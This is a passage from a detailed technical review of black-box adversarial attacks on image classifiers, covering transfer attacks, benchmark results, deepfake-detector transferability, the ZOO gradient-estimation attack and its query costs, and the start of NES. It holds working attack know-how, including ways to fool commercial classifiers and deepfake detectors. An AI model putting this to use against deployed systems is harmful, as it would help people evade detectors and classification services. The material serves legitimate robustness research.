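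Liu and colleagues also submitted 400 examples to Clarifai's commercial classifier, without using any queries to train a substitute. Most of the untargeted examples succeeded. Among the targeted ones, 57% of those made on VGG-16 and 76% of those made on an ensemble of four networks received labels unrelated to the original picture, but only 2% and 18% received a label close to the target. Clarifai labeled one picture of a pug, whose target was "sea lion", as "sea seal" and "ocean". Its labels differed from ImageNet's, so the researchers had to judge closeness themselves. The ensemble's pictures were also changed more than VGG-16's, about 31 compared with 24, which may explain some of the ensemble's advantage.

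### Nearly perpendicular gradients, similar boundaries

Liu and colleagues measured the cosine between the gradients of each pair of networks and got averages between 0.01 and 0.04, which are angles of about 88 or 89 degrees. They described the gradients as orthogonal, but they are slightly aligned, since two random directions in the networks' roughly 150,000 input dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.003. A short step of fixed L2 length along another network's gradient produces between 1% and 4% of the largest possible rise in loss.

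This is compatible with Papernot and colleagues' finding that the gradient signs of their digit substitutes agreed with those of the attacked network more often than chance. Their significance test can detect even slight agreement, whereas Liu and colleagues measured its size. The digit networks were also much smaller, and the substitutes were trained on the attacked network's labels. Goodfellow and colleagues had explained transfer on small datasets by the close alignment of adversarial changes with a model's weights, but Liu and colleagues concluded that this explanation does not hold for ImageNet networks.

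To study why untargeted examples transfer so often, Liu and colleagues altered a photograph of an anemone fish in two directions, along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction at right angles to it. They recorded the label each of the five networks gave at every point of this plane. Each network gave the correct label only in a central region, and the edges of the five regions nearly coincided. All the regions were narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction, even backwards along the gradient, which at first makes VGG-16 more confident in the correct label. The networks therefore share directions in which the correct region is narrow, although their gradients at the original photograph barely agree. This is only one photograph, but the result fits the transfer rates.

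The linear formula is also less accurate for changes this large. As Liu and colleagues moved another picture along VGG-16's gradient, ResNet-152's label for it switched between wrong and correct several times. The formula describes the attacked model well for a short step, but for a change of 23 it can only indicate which surrogates are likely to do better.

The same plane helps explain why targeted examples fail. Depending on the network, points in the plane received only 9 to 21 of the 1,000 possible labels, so an attacker could not reach any other class by moving within it, however far. A single gradient step towards a target class succeeded only about 1% of the time, even on the surrogate itself.

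An untargeted example only has to leave the region of the correct label, which is similar for all the networks. A targeted example has to enter the region of one particular wrong label, and the location of that region varies much more between networks. When an untargeted example fooled two networks at once, they gave the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases. That is a high rate given 999 possible wrong labels, but in most cases the labels still differed.

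Liu and colleagues looked at a second plane, which contained a targeted example made on four networks. The target regions of those four lined up well. The fifth network's target region in that plane was much smaller.

### Removing what is specific to the surrogate

If a surrogate's gradient is mostly its own and only slightly shared, an attacker should try to keep the shared part and cancel the rest. Averaging over several surrogates does this, and the linear picture shows how much it can achieve. Suppose that every pair of networks has gradients with the same cosine c, and that the attacker averages k surrogate gradients of equal length. The parts specific to each surrogate partly cancel, and the cosine between the average and the attacked model's gradient becomes

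$$\frac{c\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)c}}$$

With c = 0.03 and four surrogates this is 0.057, nearly twice the value for one surrogate. But doubling such a small number doesn't explain the jump from 4% to 46%. Liu and colleagues also tried a single step along the ensemble's gradient, and the fifth network assigned at most 1% of those targeted examples to the chosen class. The benefit must therefore come from taking repeated steps and recomputing all the gradients after each one. The attack continues until it reaches a point where several different networks together favour the target class. Such points are more likely to fool another network, though they are rarer than points that fool one.

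Researchers have since published well over a hundred methods for improving transfer. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* reviews them and tests many under the same conditions. The untargeted tests use 1,000 pictures, ten steps and a bound of 16/255, or about 0.063. Most of the examples come from one surrogate, ResNet-50. The table gives success rates in percent on two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, ViT and Swin. Vision transformers divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other.

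| Method | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Ten plain steps | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| Momentum and gradients from nearby points | 70.8 | 57.3 | 31.9 | 53.5 |
| Momentum and random resizing | 71.0 | 57.1 | 27.5 | 45.3 |
| Search for a flat region of high loss (MEF) | 95.3 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 88.3 |
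| Many combined transformations (OPS) | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.3 |

Examples made with ten plain steps transferred to other models less well than those made with one, because the extra steps had fitted them to ResNet-50. The ten-step examples fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time, compared with 49.2% for the single-step examples.

*Momentum* reduces this overfitting by keeping a running total of past gradients and using the sign of the total for each step:

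$$m_{t+1}=\mu\,m_t+\frac{\nabla_x L(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t,y)\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m_{t+1})\big)$$

The factor μ sets how quickly old gradients fade. A slope that reverses from one point to the next mostly cancels out of the total, while one that persists along the path builds up. Some methods also average the gradients at several points near the current picture. MEF searches for a region where the loss is high at every nearby point, so that a small difference between two models' losses is less likely to make the attack fail.

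*Input variation* changes the picture before computing each gradient. The simplest version resizes the picture at random and pads it back to its original dimensions. This steers the attack away from patterns that work only at exact pixel positions and towards patterns that still work after the change. Other versions shuffle blocks of the picture or mix in a little of another photograph. OPS, the best method in the table, combines many transformations with random perturbations and accumulates the gradients.

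An attacker with only one network can also make variants of it. One method, LGV, continues the surrogate's training at a high learning rate, saves several sets of weights and attacks them in random order. Another, MBA, fine-tunes the surrogate once to obtain a probability distribution over its weights and draws several models from it. In the review's ensemble test, MBA fooled ViT 53.7% of the time, compared with 32.2% for a plain average of four different networks. In *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) adjust the surrogate during the attack. Their method changes the perturbation to raise the surrogate's loss and changes the surrogate's weights to lower it, so a perturbation that relies on one fragile feature of the surrogate stops working. The method also learns a good starting perturbation, and they report a 26.2%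 gain in success across ten attacked ImageNet models.

These methods make no extra queries, but they require more computation. The review notes that many recent ones gain their advantage by calculating gradients over many copies of each picture, and recommends that researchers report this extra computation.

### How far to trust the benchmark

The untargeted results are strong enough that the old complaint about unreliability seems outdated, at least for ordinary networks. Targeted results vary much more. With 300 steps and the same bound, the review's plain ensemble, which uses the averaging method from 2016, reached the chosen class less than 1% of the time on each of four transformers. The 2016 tests, which had a success rate of 11–46% on the fifth network, allowed much larger changes and used only convolutional networks.

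The best targeted method in the review's results was L2T, which learns a new combination of transformations at each step. With examples made on ResNet-50 alone, it reached the chosen class on 79–89% of pictures for three other convolutional networks and on 42–94% for the four transformers. The review concludes that methods designed for targeted attacks generally do better at them, but L2T was designed for untargeted attacks and had the highest average success rate, 56.6%. The best method designed for targeted attacks, M3D, which trains a generator network to make the adversarial examples, averaged 46.8%, though it beat L2T on VGG-16. OPS, the best untargeted method, reached the chosen class on only 13–34% of pictures across the same seven networks, so an attacker can't assume that a method's untargeted ranking applies to targeted attacks.

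The review found that several newer momentum methods do worse than an older one that averages nearby gradients. The newer methods apparently looked like improvements because their inventors had compared them with weaker baselines. The review's averages can also mislead. For the plain untargeted ensemble, it gives an average success rate of 66.8% over thirteen models and defences, but four of the thirteen are the surrogates, and the average over the other nine is 52.2%.

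Using a single surrogate also limits what the benchmark can show about the methods. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that in the common test, which uses an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, high success can come from the choice of surrogate alone, so this kind of test can overestimate how well attacks transfer.

### Sixty deepfake detectors

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) varied the surrogate systematically in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, a study of classifiers that label a face as real or manipulated. They trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets, and used each as a surrogate against the other 59, which makes 3,540 ordered pairs. The attacker had to make 2,000 manipulated faces pass as real, with the perturbation bounded by 8/255,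 or about 0.03.

Two attacks were run on every surrogate: AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks for testing robustness, and a Carlini–Wagner attack with input variation, which averages its loss over small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise. Both fooled the surrogate they were run on more than 99% of the time. On other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded 7.21% of the time on average and the Carlini–Wagner attack 19.52%.

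Individual pairs vary widely around these averages. Mamede and colleagues compared pairs that did and did not share a given characteristic, holding the other characteristics fixed. The table shows how many percentage points higher the success rate was for pairs that shared each characteristic.

| What the two detectors share | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner with random transformations |
|---|---|---|
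| Exact architecture | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Only the broad family, convolutional or transformer | 3.73 | 7.12 |

The best surrogate therefore depends on the attack. Matching the target's architecture matters most for AutoAttack, while starting from the same pretrained weights and using similar data matters more for the other attack. Many developers build their classifiers from one of a few public pretrained networks, so an attacker may guess the right one without knowing anything else about the target.

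The small effect of a shared family also agrees with a 2016 result that had seemed odd. Liu and colleagues found that examples made on one ResNet did not necessarily transfer better to another ResNet than examples made on VGG-16 did. Their five networks were all trained on ImageNet, and no two had exactly the same architecture, so the pairs differed mainly in the characteristics that matter less for transfer.

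Mamede and colleagues also counted an image as vulnerable if any example made from it, using any other detector and either attack, fooled the attacked detector. The average success rate was then 96.37%. It fell to 64.48% when they excluded surrogates that shared the attacked detector's architecture or whose training data included all of its manipulated images. These figures are upper bounds, because an attacker would have to know which example to use. With 59 surrogates and two attacks, there are 118 candidates per image, so finding one that works could take up to 118 queries, far fewer than coordinate finite differences need for a single gradient.

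The results may not carry over fully to other classifiers. A detector has only two classes, so any change of label is the one the attacker wants, and the study does not cover attacks that must reach one particular class among a thousand. Many of the detectors also performed poorly on kinds of manipulation they had not been trained on. Some images probably lay close to the decision threshold, where a small change in almost any direction could be enough to change the label.

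### What the attacker cannot measure

Transfer attacks are unreliable in the sense that the attacker can't calculate beforehand whether an example will transfer. The attacker knows ε and the surrogate's gradient, but the transfer condition also contains m, ‖g‖₁ and a, which can't be calculated without the attacked model's gradient or scores. Testing an example on other networks gives only a rough forecast. In 2016 that forecast would have been anywhere from 11% to 46%, depending on which network the attacker had kept for the test.

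If the attacked model returns scores, the attacker can use a few queries to measure the quantity in the condition instead of relying on the forecast. The attacker submits the original picture and a copy moved a very short distance along the sign of the surrogate's gradient, then divides the change in loss by that distance. The result is ‖g‖₁(2a − 1). If the model returns only labels, the attacker can only count successes, as with a substitute.

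An attacker who can't query an ordinary image classifier can now expect good results if they have many pictures and accept any wrong label. They may still succeed if they need one picture to receive one particular label, since the best methods do this more often than not on most of the networks in the review. But the same method reached the target label on 94% of pictures for one transformer and 42% for another, and without queries the attacker can't tell which of the two an unknown classifier resembles.

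## Estimating the gradient one pixel at a time

An attacker who can read the attacked model's scores does not need a surrogate, because small changes in the scores reveal the model's gradient. Chen and colleagues used this idea in 2017 to build ZOO, named after zeroth-order optimization, a family of methods that minimize a function using only its values. *Prior Convictions* (2018), which presents a later black-box attack, credits them with first using basic finite differences for this purpose. Fooling a small digit classifier without its gradients has since become a test problem for zeroth-order optimization more broadly, and *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025) still uses it to compare optimizers.

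### A loss that needs only probabilities

ZOO has the same goal as Carlini and Wagner's attack. It minimizes the squared L2 size of the change plus a constant c times a loss that is zero once the target class wins. Carlini and Wagner computed that loss from logits, which a service doesn't normally return. Chen and colleagues used the logarithms of the returned probabilities instead:

$$f(x,t)=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}\log p_i(x)-\log p_t(x),\;-\kappa\Big)$$

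Here p_i(x) is the probability that the attacked model assigns to class i, and t is the target class. For an untargeted attack, the loss is the log probability of the correct class minus that of the most probable other class. Chen and colleagues set κ to zero when they attacked a model directly.

They describe this loss as inspired by the original, but the two are identical if the probabilities come from a softmax and arrive at full precision. The softmax divides the exponential of each logit Z_i by the sum of all the exponentials, so

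$$\log p_i-\log p_t=\Big(Z_i-\log\sum_j e^{Z_j}\Big)-\Big(Z_t-\log\sum_j e^{Z_j}\Big)=Z_i-Z_t$$

The attacker can therefore calculate the white-box loss exactly and lacks only its gradient.

The logarithm matters because a well-trained network usually gives nearly all the probability to one class. In the paper's hardest example, Inception-v3 gave a photograph of a bagel a 97% probability of being a bagel and a 0.0006% probability of being a grand piano, the target class. If a small change to the image raises the piano's logit by 0.01, its probability rises only from 0.0006% to 0.000606%. The gap between the two probabilities barely changes, while the gap between their logarithms shrinks by 0.01. Without the logarithm, the attacker would see an almost flat function until the piano's probability was much higher.

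### Two queries per slope

To measure one slope, ZOO raises and lowers a single input number by a small amount h and compares the losses. This is the symmetric difference quotient:

$$\hat g_i=\frac{f(x+h\,e_i)-f(x-h\,e_i)}{2h}$$

The vector e_i has a 1 in position i and zeros everywhere else. Chen and colleagues set h to 0.0001, about a fortieth of the step between neighbouring colour values in an ordinary image file. The attack therefore requires an interface that accepts changes this small and returns scores precise enough to show their effect.

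Measuring on both sides of a point cancels most of the error from the function's curvature. For example, the true slope of f(x) = x³ at x = 1 is 3. With h = 0.1, the symmetric quotient gives (1.331 − 0.729)/0.2 = 3.01, while a one-sided difference gives (1.331 − 1)/0.1 = 3.31. For a smooth function, the symmetric quotient's error shrinks with the square of h.

The two-sided difference is probably more accurate than the attack needs. Chen and colleagues point out that rough slopes are usually enough. A one-sided difference needs only one new query per slope, because all the slopes can share the loss at the current picture, so 128 slopes would take 129 queries instead of 256. With h as small as 0.0001, the attack could probably have saved nearly half its queries this way with little drop in its success rate.

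The shared query also provides a second derivative for each number:

$$\hat s_i=\frac{f(x+h\,e_i)-2f(x)+f(x-h\,e_i)}{h^2}$$

In the example, this gives (1.331 − 2 + 0.729)/0.01 = 6, the correct value. An attacker can use the second derivative in Newton's method, which fits a parabola to the three measurements and steps towards its lowest point. If the second derivative is negative, the parabola has no lowest point, and ZOO uses only the slope.

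Newton's method performed worse than the version that used only slopes. On MNIST it took about twice as long per untargeted attack, and on CIFAR-10 its targeted examples had an average L2 change of 0.54, compared with 0.40. One likely reason is that dividing by h², or 0.00000001, magnifies any error in the scores tens of thousands of times more than the slope formula does. IBM's *ZOO-Attack*, the published code, describes Newton's method as more stable near the best solution but otherwise recommends the slopes-only version with tuned settings.

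### Updating before the gradient is complete

ZOO uses *coordinate descent*, which means it picks some input numbers at random, measures their slopes, changes those numbers immediately and then picks others. Chen and colleagues used batches of 128 to make good use of their graphics card, so each iteration takes 256 queries. Ordinary gradient descent with these slopes would need a full gradient for every step, which takes about half a million queries for Inception-v3. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) mistakenly gives that figure for each step of ZOO.

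The size of each update comes from Adam, a standard method for training neural networks. For every input number, Adam keeps a running average m of its slopes and another, v, of their squares:

$$m_i\leftarrow 0.9\,m_i+0.1\,\hat g_i,\qquad v_i\leftarrow 0.999\,v_i+0.001\,\hat g_i^2,\qquad x_i\leftarrow x_i-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_i}{\sqrt{\hat v_i}}$$

The hats on m and v mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. The formula leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. When ZOO updates a number for the first time, the corrected averages are the slope and its square, so dividing the first by the square root of the second gives 1 or −1. The number therefore moves by exactly the step size η, however steep the slope, much as in FGSM. Later steps stay close to that size if the slopes keep the same sign, but shrink if the slopes keep changing sign, because they then cancel in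 m.

Each iteration uses only a small part of the gradient. If the 128 numbers are a random selection from the 268,203 in an Inception picture, their slopes contain on average 0.05% of the gradient's squared length, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.02 with the full gradient. Random selection eventually reaches every number, and the attack can change the picture without first using queries to estimate the full gradient. But at 128 numbers per iteration, one pass over an Inception picture takes nearly 2,100 iterations.

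Chen and colleagues also had trouble estimating the gradient for very dark and very bright pixels. Carlini and Wagner keep each pixel value x between 0 and 1 by writing it as (1 + tanh w)/2 and adjusting w, which may be any number. The derivative of x with respect to w is 2x(1 − x), which is nearly zero when x is close to 0 or 1. For a pixel at 0.001, changing w by 0.0001 moves the pixel by only 0.0000002, and the difference in the scores is lost to rounding. Most pixels in MNIST's handwritten digits are pure black, so for that dataset Chen and colleagues adjusted the pixel values directly and clipped them to the allowed range. On CIFAR-10 photographs, which have few pixels this dark or bright, the tanh version converged faster.

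### Starting with a coarse pattern

For ImageNet, an attacker using ZOO adjusts a pattern of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. The attacker stretches this pattern to 299 by 299 pixels by bilinear interpolation and adds the result to the full-resolution photograph. Bilinear interpolation fills in each new pixel with a weighted average of the nearest pixels in the small pattern.

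Each slope now measures how much the loss changes when a soft patch about nine pixels wide gets slightly brighter in one colour. A full set of slopes takes 6,144 queries, 87 times fewer than before. A batch of 128 slopes typically has a cosine of 0.2 with the gradient in this smaller space. However, the attacker can't add detail finer than the small grid allows, and attacks on some pictures may need it.

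For such pictures, ZOO enlarges the search space in steps, which Chen and colleagues call a hierarchical attack. When progress slows, the attacker stretches the current pattern to 64 by 64, and later to 128 by 128. The larger grid can still represent the existing pattern, so the attacker adds detail to it instead of starting again. In the bagel attack, the enlargements came after 2,000 and 10,000 iterations. At 128 updates per iteration, ZOO had by the second enlargement adjusted each number in the smallest grid about 83 times on average, and each number in the middle grid another 83 times. If it had used all 268,203 numbers from the start, the whole run of 20,000 iterations would have adjusted each one fewer than ten times on average.

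The larger grids also use *importance sampling*, choosing some numbers more often than others. The attack divides the picture into regions, finds the largest change so far in each region and colour, and makes the chance of picking a number proportional to that change. It updates these chances as it runs. Corners and edges usually matter less than the main object, and for the bagel the red values changed more than the green or blue ones. Chen and colleagues sample the smallest grid evenly, because the attack must try changes across the picture before the important regions can be identified.

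### What the attack achieved

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, ZOO performed almost as well as Carlini and Wagner's attack, which had full access to the network. Chen and colleagues used 200 test images for untargeted attacks and 100 for targeted ones, and tried to make the network misclassify each of the 100 as each of the nine wrong classes. The table gives success rates and the average L2 size of the changes.

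| Task | White-box success | ZOO success | White-box L2 | ZOO L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 100% | 100% | 1.48 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, targeted | 100% | 98.9% | 2.01 | 1.99 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 100% | 100% | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 100% | 96.8% | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 100% | 88.9% | 0.37 | 1.20 |

The ImageNet test used 150 photographs, the 32-by-32 grid throughout, and a limit of 1,500 iterations. The changes were three times as large as the white-box attack's but still tiny. Their L2 distance of 1.20, spread over 268,203 pixel values, is a root mean square of about 0.6 on the 0–255 scale. Liu and colleagues' transfer attacks on ImageNet networks needed changes of 23 or more on the same scale to fool most other networks.

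Chen and colleagues tested a targeted attack on ImageNet with only one picture, the bagel. They picked it because the untargeted attack had failed on it, and they chose "grand piano" as the target because the network gave that label such a low probability. The full method succeeded at iteration 15,227 and used the rest of its 20,000 iterations to reduce the change to the picture. They then repeated the attack with one technique removed at a time.

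| Version | First success | Final L2 change | Final total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All techniques | Iteration 15,227 | 3.43 | 11.7 |
| Without stepwise enlargement | None | – | 62.4 |
| Without importance sampling | Iteration 17,403 | 3.63 | 13.2 |
| Without resetting Adam | Iteration 15,227 | 3.48 | 12.1 |

The reset clears Adam's running averages when the attack first succeeds. Chen and colleagues found that without the reset, the old averages kept pushing the picture further towards the piano when the attack should have been shrinking the change.

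Stepwise enlargement made the largest difference. With c fixed at 10 and the probabilities given above, the total loss starts at about 120, so it had roughly halved when the run without enlargement ran out of iterations. Importance sampling saved 2,176 iterations, but luck could account for some or all of that, because ZOO picks numbers at random and Chen and colleagues report one run per version on one picture.

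The piano label also led by a very small margin. The bagel's probability fell from 97% to about 0.6%, and the piano's rose to just over 0.6%. No other class scored higher, so the network must have spread its probability across well over a hundred classes. This counts as a success by the usual definition, but a service that hides labels below a confidence threshold might return no label. A larger κ would have required a wider margin and taken more queries.

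### How many queries this takes

Chen and colleagues report minutes, not queries. The totals below are computed from the settings in their paper, at 256 queries per iteration.

| Attack | Iterations | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, for each value of c | up to 3,000 | up to 768,000 |
| CIFAR-10, for each value of c | up to 1,000 | up to 256,000 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | up to 1,500 | up to 384,000 |
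| ImageNet, bagel to grand piano | 20,000 | 5.12 million |
| The same, up to the first success | 15,227 | 3.9 million |

On the two small datasets, the attack tries up to nine values of the trade-off constant c for each image. It can therefore use up to 6.9 million queries per image on MNIST and 2.3 million on CIFAR-10, although a run stops early if the loss hasn't fallen for 100 iterations. On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues fixed c because the search would have taken too much computation. Even so, finding the first adversarial version of the bagel image would have cost over $9,000 at Clarifai's 2018 price.

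The reported times fit these totals. The untargeted ImageNet attacks took about 20 minutes and the bagel attack took 260, which both work out at 320 to 330 queries a second. A graphics card in the attacker's own computer can manage that rate, but with a service that answered ten queries a second, it would take four and a half days before the bagel was first classified as a piano.

Three later papers reran ZOO and counted its queries: *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018), *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) and *Towards Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversary with Zeroth-Order Natural Gradient Descent* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020). At least one of ZOO's inventors worked on each paper, so the researchers presumably knew how to run it. But each paper also presents a new attack, which looks better the more queries ZOO needs.

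| Rerun of ZOO | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, untargeted, mean | 8,300 (100%) | 6,500 (99.8%) | 16,800 (98.9%) |
| Tu and colleagues, targeted, mean | 13,000–36,000 (99.4%) | 10,000–26,000 (97%) | 2.2 million (76%) |
| Alzantot and colleagues, targeted, median | 2.1 million (98%) | 2.1 million (93.3%) | 2.6 million (18%) |

The percentages are success rates, and the query counts cover only successful attacks. Tu's and Alzantot's query counts differ by a factor of 60 to 200 on the same small datasets and a similar task.

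The figures most likely differ because the two papers counted different things. Tu and colleagues stopped counting at the first adversarial example. Alzantot and colleagues describe their figure as the queries needed for success, but their CIFAR-10 median, 2,064,798, is 90% of the maximum for a full search over nine values of c. It therefore appears to cover the entire search, including the queries used to make an existing success less visible. On these small images, an attacker needs about 10,000 queries to find a first picture that works, but may need a hundred times as many to find the smallest possible change. Tu and colleagues' version also used a reduced grid on both small datasets and adjusted c during the run, which must account for part of the difference.

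On ImageNet the two query counts agree, but the success rates differ. Alzantot and colleagues used the original configuration on 100 images with random targets and reached the target on only 18. Tu and colleagues reached it on 38 of 50. Tu's version multiplied the weight on the loss by ten after every 1,000 iterations without a success, which would help on pictures where the original constant was too small. It also kept the search at about 3,000 numbers, the size of the original 32-by-32 grid, throughout the attack. Enlarging the grid in steps may therefore have been essential for the bagel but not for most pictures.

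For targeted attacks, both reruns and the bagel example support the 2017 estimate by Ilyas and colleagues of millions of queries per ImageNet picture. For untargeted attacks the estimate is too high, since Chen and colleagues' own settings allow at most 384,000 queries and Zhao and colleagues measured an average of 16,800. Ilyas and colleagues said in 2018 that they had not compared ZOO directly with their own attack, because ZOO minimizes an L2 distance over a fixed number of iterations while theirs stays within an L-infinity bound.

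### Was the comparison with substitutes fair?

Chen and colleagues presented ZOO as a way to avoid training a substitute and losing success when adversarial examples transfer from it to the target model. For comparison, they trained substitutes by Papernot and colleagues' method and attacked them with FGSM and with Carlini and Wagner's attack. ZOO succeeded far more often against the target model than the transferred examples did.

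| Task | Substitute with FGSM | Substitute with Carlini–Wagner | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 40.6% | 33.3% | 100% |
| MNIST, targeted | 7.48% | 26.74% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 76.1% | 25.3% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 11.48% | 5.3% | 96.8% |

The substitutes' examples failed more often than ZOO's, even though two of the conditions favoured the substitutes. They had exactly the same architecture as the attacked model, and they were allowed much larger changes, which were much easier to see. In targeted attacks, Carlini–Wagner examples made on the substitutes had an average L2 change of 5.3 on MNIST, compared with 2.0 for ZOO, and 5.7 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.4. FGSM could change every pixel value by up to 0.4, which allows an L2 distance of 22 on a CIFAR-10 picture.

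ZOO, however, was allowed far more queries. Chen and colleagues started each substitute with 150 images and expanded the set in five rounds. By the doubling rule, that is 150 × 32 = 4,800 queries, made once for all the test images. On MNIST, ZOO could use 160 times as many on one image with one value of c. With only 4,800 queries per digit, ZOO would have had 18 iterations, enough to adjust each pixel about three times. Many of its attacks would have failed at that limit, since Zhao and colleagues measured an average of 8,300 queries even for the easier, untargeted task.

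ZOO also used the probabilities, while Papernot and colleagues' recipe uses only labels. The substitutes could probably have been considerably better, too. On digits, Papernot and colleagues' own attack on MetaMind succeeded more often at smaller values of ε, as did Juuti and colleagues' tuned version, which used 102,400 queries.

Zhao and colleagues' transfer baseline also had higher success rates than the one in the ZOO paper. They trained a surrogate on the attacked model's labels and attacked it with Carlini and Wagner's method. On MNIST, 82% of untargeted examples transferred, compared with 33.3% in the ZOO paper, and on CIFAR-10, 85% did, compared with 25.3%. Larger changes to the images may explain some of the gap, since Zhao and colleagues' own attack had generous bounds of 0.4 on digits and 0.2 on photographs.

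FGSM was a particularly poor choice for the targeted tests, because a single step rarely moves an image into a chosen class. An attack that fooled the MNIST model 40.6% of the time and spread its errors evenly over the nine wrong digits would hit any given target 4.5% of the time. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives 8.5%. The measured rates, 7.48% and 11.48%, are only slightly higher, so the single step did little to steer images toward the target class.

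A better substitute would have greatly narrowed the gap in the untargeted tests, but it probably wouldn't have closed the gap in the targeted ones, where even Juuti and colleagues' improved method failed on most digits. The comparison supports the claim that ZOO is more reliable when the attacker can read scores and make as many queries as it needs. It doesn't show which method does better with the same number of queries.

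### One training run or one search per picture

Suppose that training a substitute takes S queries, that the attacker then submits one finished example for each of N pictures, and that ZOO takes Q queries per picture. The totals are

$$\text{substitute: } S+N\qquad\qquad \text{ZOO: } N\,Q$$

and the substitute uses fewer queries once N exceeds S/(Q − 1). The table works this out for several pairs of figures. The value of S for ImageNet, 1.28 million, comes from the doubling rule in Papernot and colleagues' recipe.

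| Case | S | Q | Substitute uses fewer queries from |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, settings of the ZOO paper, one value of c | 4,800 | 768,000 | the 1st picture |
| MNIST, untargeted, until first success | 4,800 | 8,300 | the 1st picture |
| MNIST, untargeted, larger substitute | 102,400 | 8,300 | the 13th picture |
| MNIST, targeted, larger substitute | 102,400 | 13,300 | the 8th picture |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 1.28 million | 16,800 | the 77th picture |
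| ImageNet, targeted | 1.28 million | 2.2 million | the 1st picture |

ZOO uses fewer queries only if the attacker has a few pictures and would otherwise train a large substitute. Comparing running times, as Chen and colleagues did, gives a different result. On MNIST, training the substitute took 6.16 minutes and each untargeted ZOO attack took 1.38 minutes, so ZOO was faster for up to four pictures. ZOO was this fast only because the attacked network ran on their own machine and could process hundreds of thousands of queries in that time.

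The calculation so far counts queries per attempted picture, but the attacker cares about queries per success. If a share p of the substitute's examples transfer, each success takes an average of (S + N)/(pN) queries. With Juuti and colleagues' targeted rate of 39% and 102,400 queries, a thousand digits give about 390 successes at 265 queries each. ZOO would succeed on almost all of them, at over 13,000 queries each. For ten digits, the substitute gives about four successes at 26,000 queries each, so ZOO needs fewer queries per success and is also more reliable. The two methods need the same number of queries per success at about 20 digits.

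An attacker who uses a substitute gives up control over which pictures succeed and has to accept larger changes. Juuti and colleagues' bound of about 0.25 allows an L2 distance of 7 on a digit, compared with ZOO's average of 2. However, an attacker using ZOO can't reuse query results on other pictures. The 3.9 million queries that got the bagel classified as a piano measured slopes around that one photograph, so an attack on the next photograph has to start over. ZOO also can't run if the service returns only labels.

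An attacker who can see the model's scores can use both methods, submitting the substitute's example first and running ZOO only on the pictures where it fails. This takes one extra query per picture and avoids a share p of the ZOO searches, so on MNIST the larger substitute makes up for its training queries after about 20 targeted digits. On ImageNet, the last row of the table is too favorable to the substitute, because nobody has shown that 1.28 million queries would produce one whose targeted examples transfer. Chen and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues left substitutes out of their ImageNet tests because training one was impractical. A downloaded surrogate needs no training queries, so it is worth trying first even for a single photograph. If it fails on a targeted attack, the ZOO search still takes about two million queries.

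## Estimating the gradient along random directions

ZOO uses two queries for each pixel value or patch whose slope it measures. In 2017 Ilyas and colleagues kept the finite difference but changed every pixel value at once, along a random vector. They adapted the method from natural evolution strategies (NES), a family of optimizers that need only a function's values, and their attack is usually called NES. The name is a little misleading because the attack involves no breeding or mutation. In their 2018 paper, Ilyas and colleagues describe the technique as closer to ordinary gradient methods than to evolutionary algorithms.

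### From a blurred loss to pairs of queries

NES works with a blurred version of the loss L, which is the average of L over random points near the picture x:

$$L_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\big[L(x+\sigma u)\big]$$

The vector u has one entry for every number in the picture, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The constant σ sets the width of the blur. Ilyas and colleagues used σ = 0.001, so a typical probe moves each colour value by about a quarter of the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

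An attacker can estimate the gradient of this blurred loss without differentiating L. The average weights the loss at each nearby point by a bell-shaped density centred on x. Moving x shifts the density but leaves the loss at every point unchanged, so only the density has to be differentiated, and its formula is known:

$$\nabla L_\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(x+\sigma u)\,u\big]$$

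In principle the attacker could query many random points, multiply each u by the loss it produced, and average the results, but estimates from single points are very noisy. The cross-entropy loss for "grand piano" was about 12 at the start of ZOO's bagel attack. Dividing 12 by 0.001 gives 12,000, so each query would add about 12,000 times a random vector to the sum, and these contributions would take a very large number of queries to cancel. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) say in *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* that practitioners rarely use one-point estimates because of this variance.

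NES therefore queries in pairs, at x + σu and x − σu, so that the 12 drops out:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[L(x+\sigma u_i)-L(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

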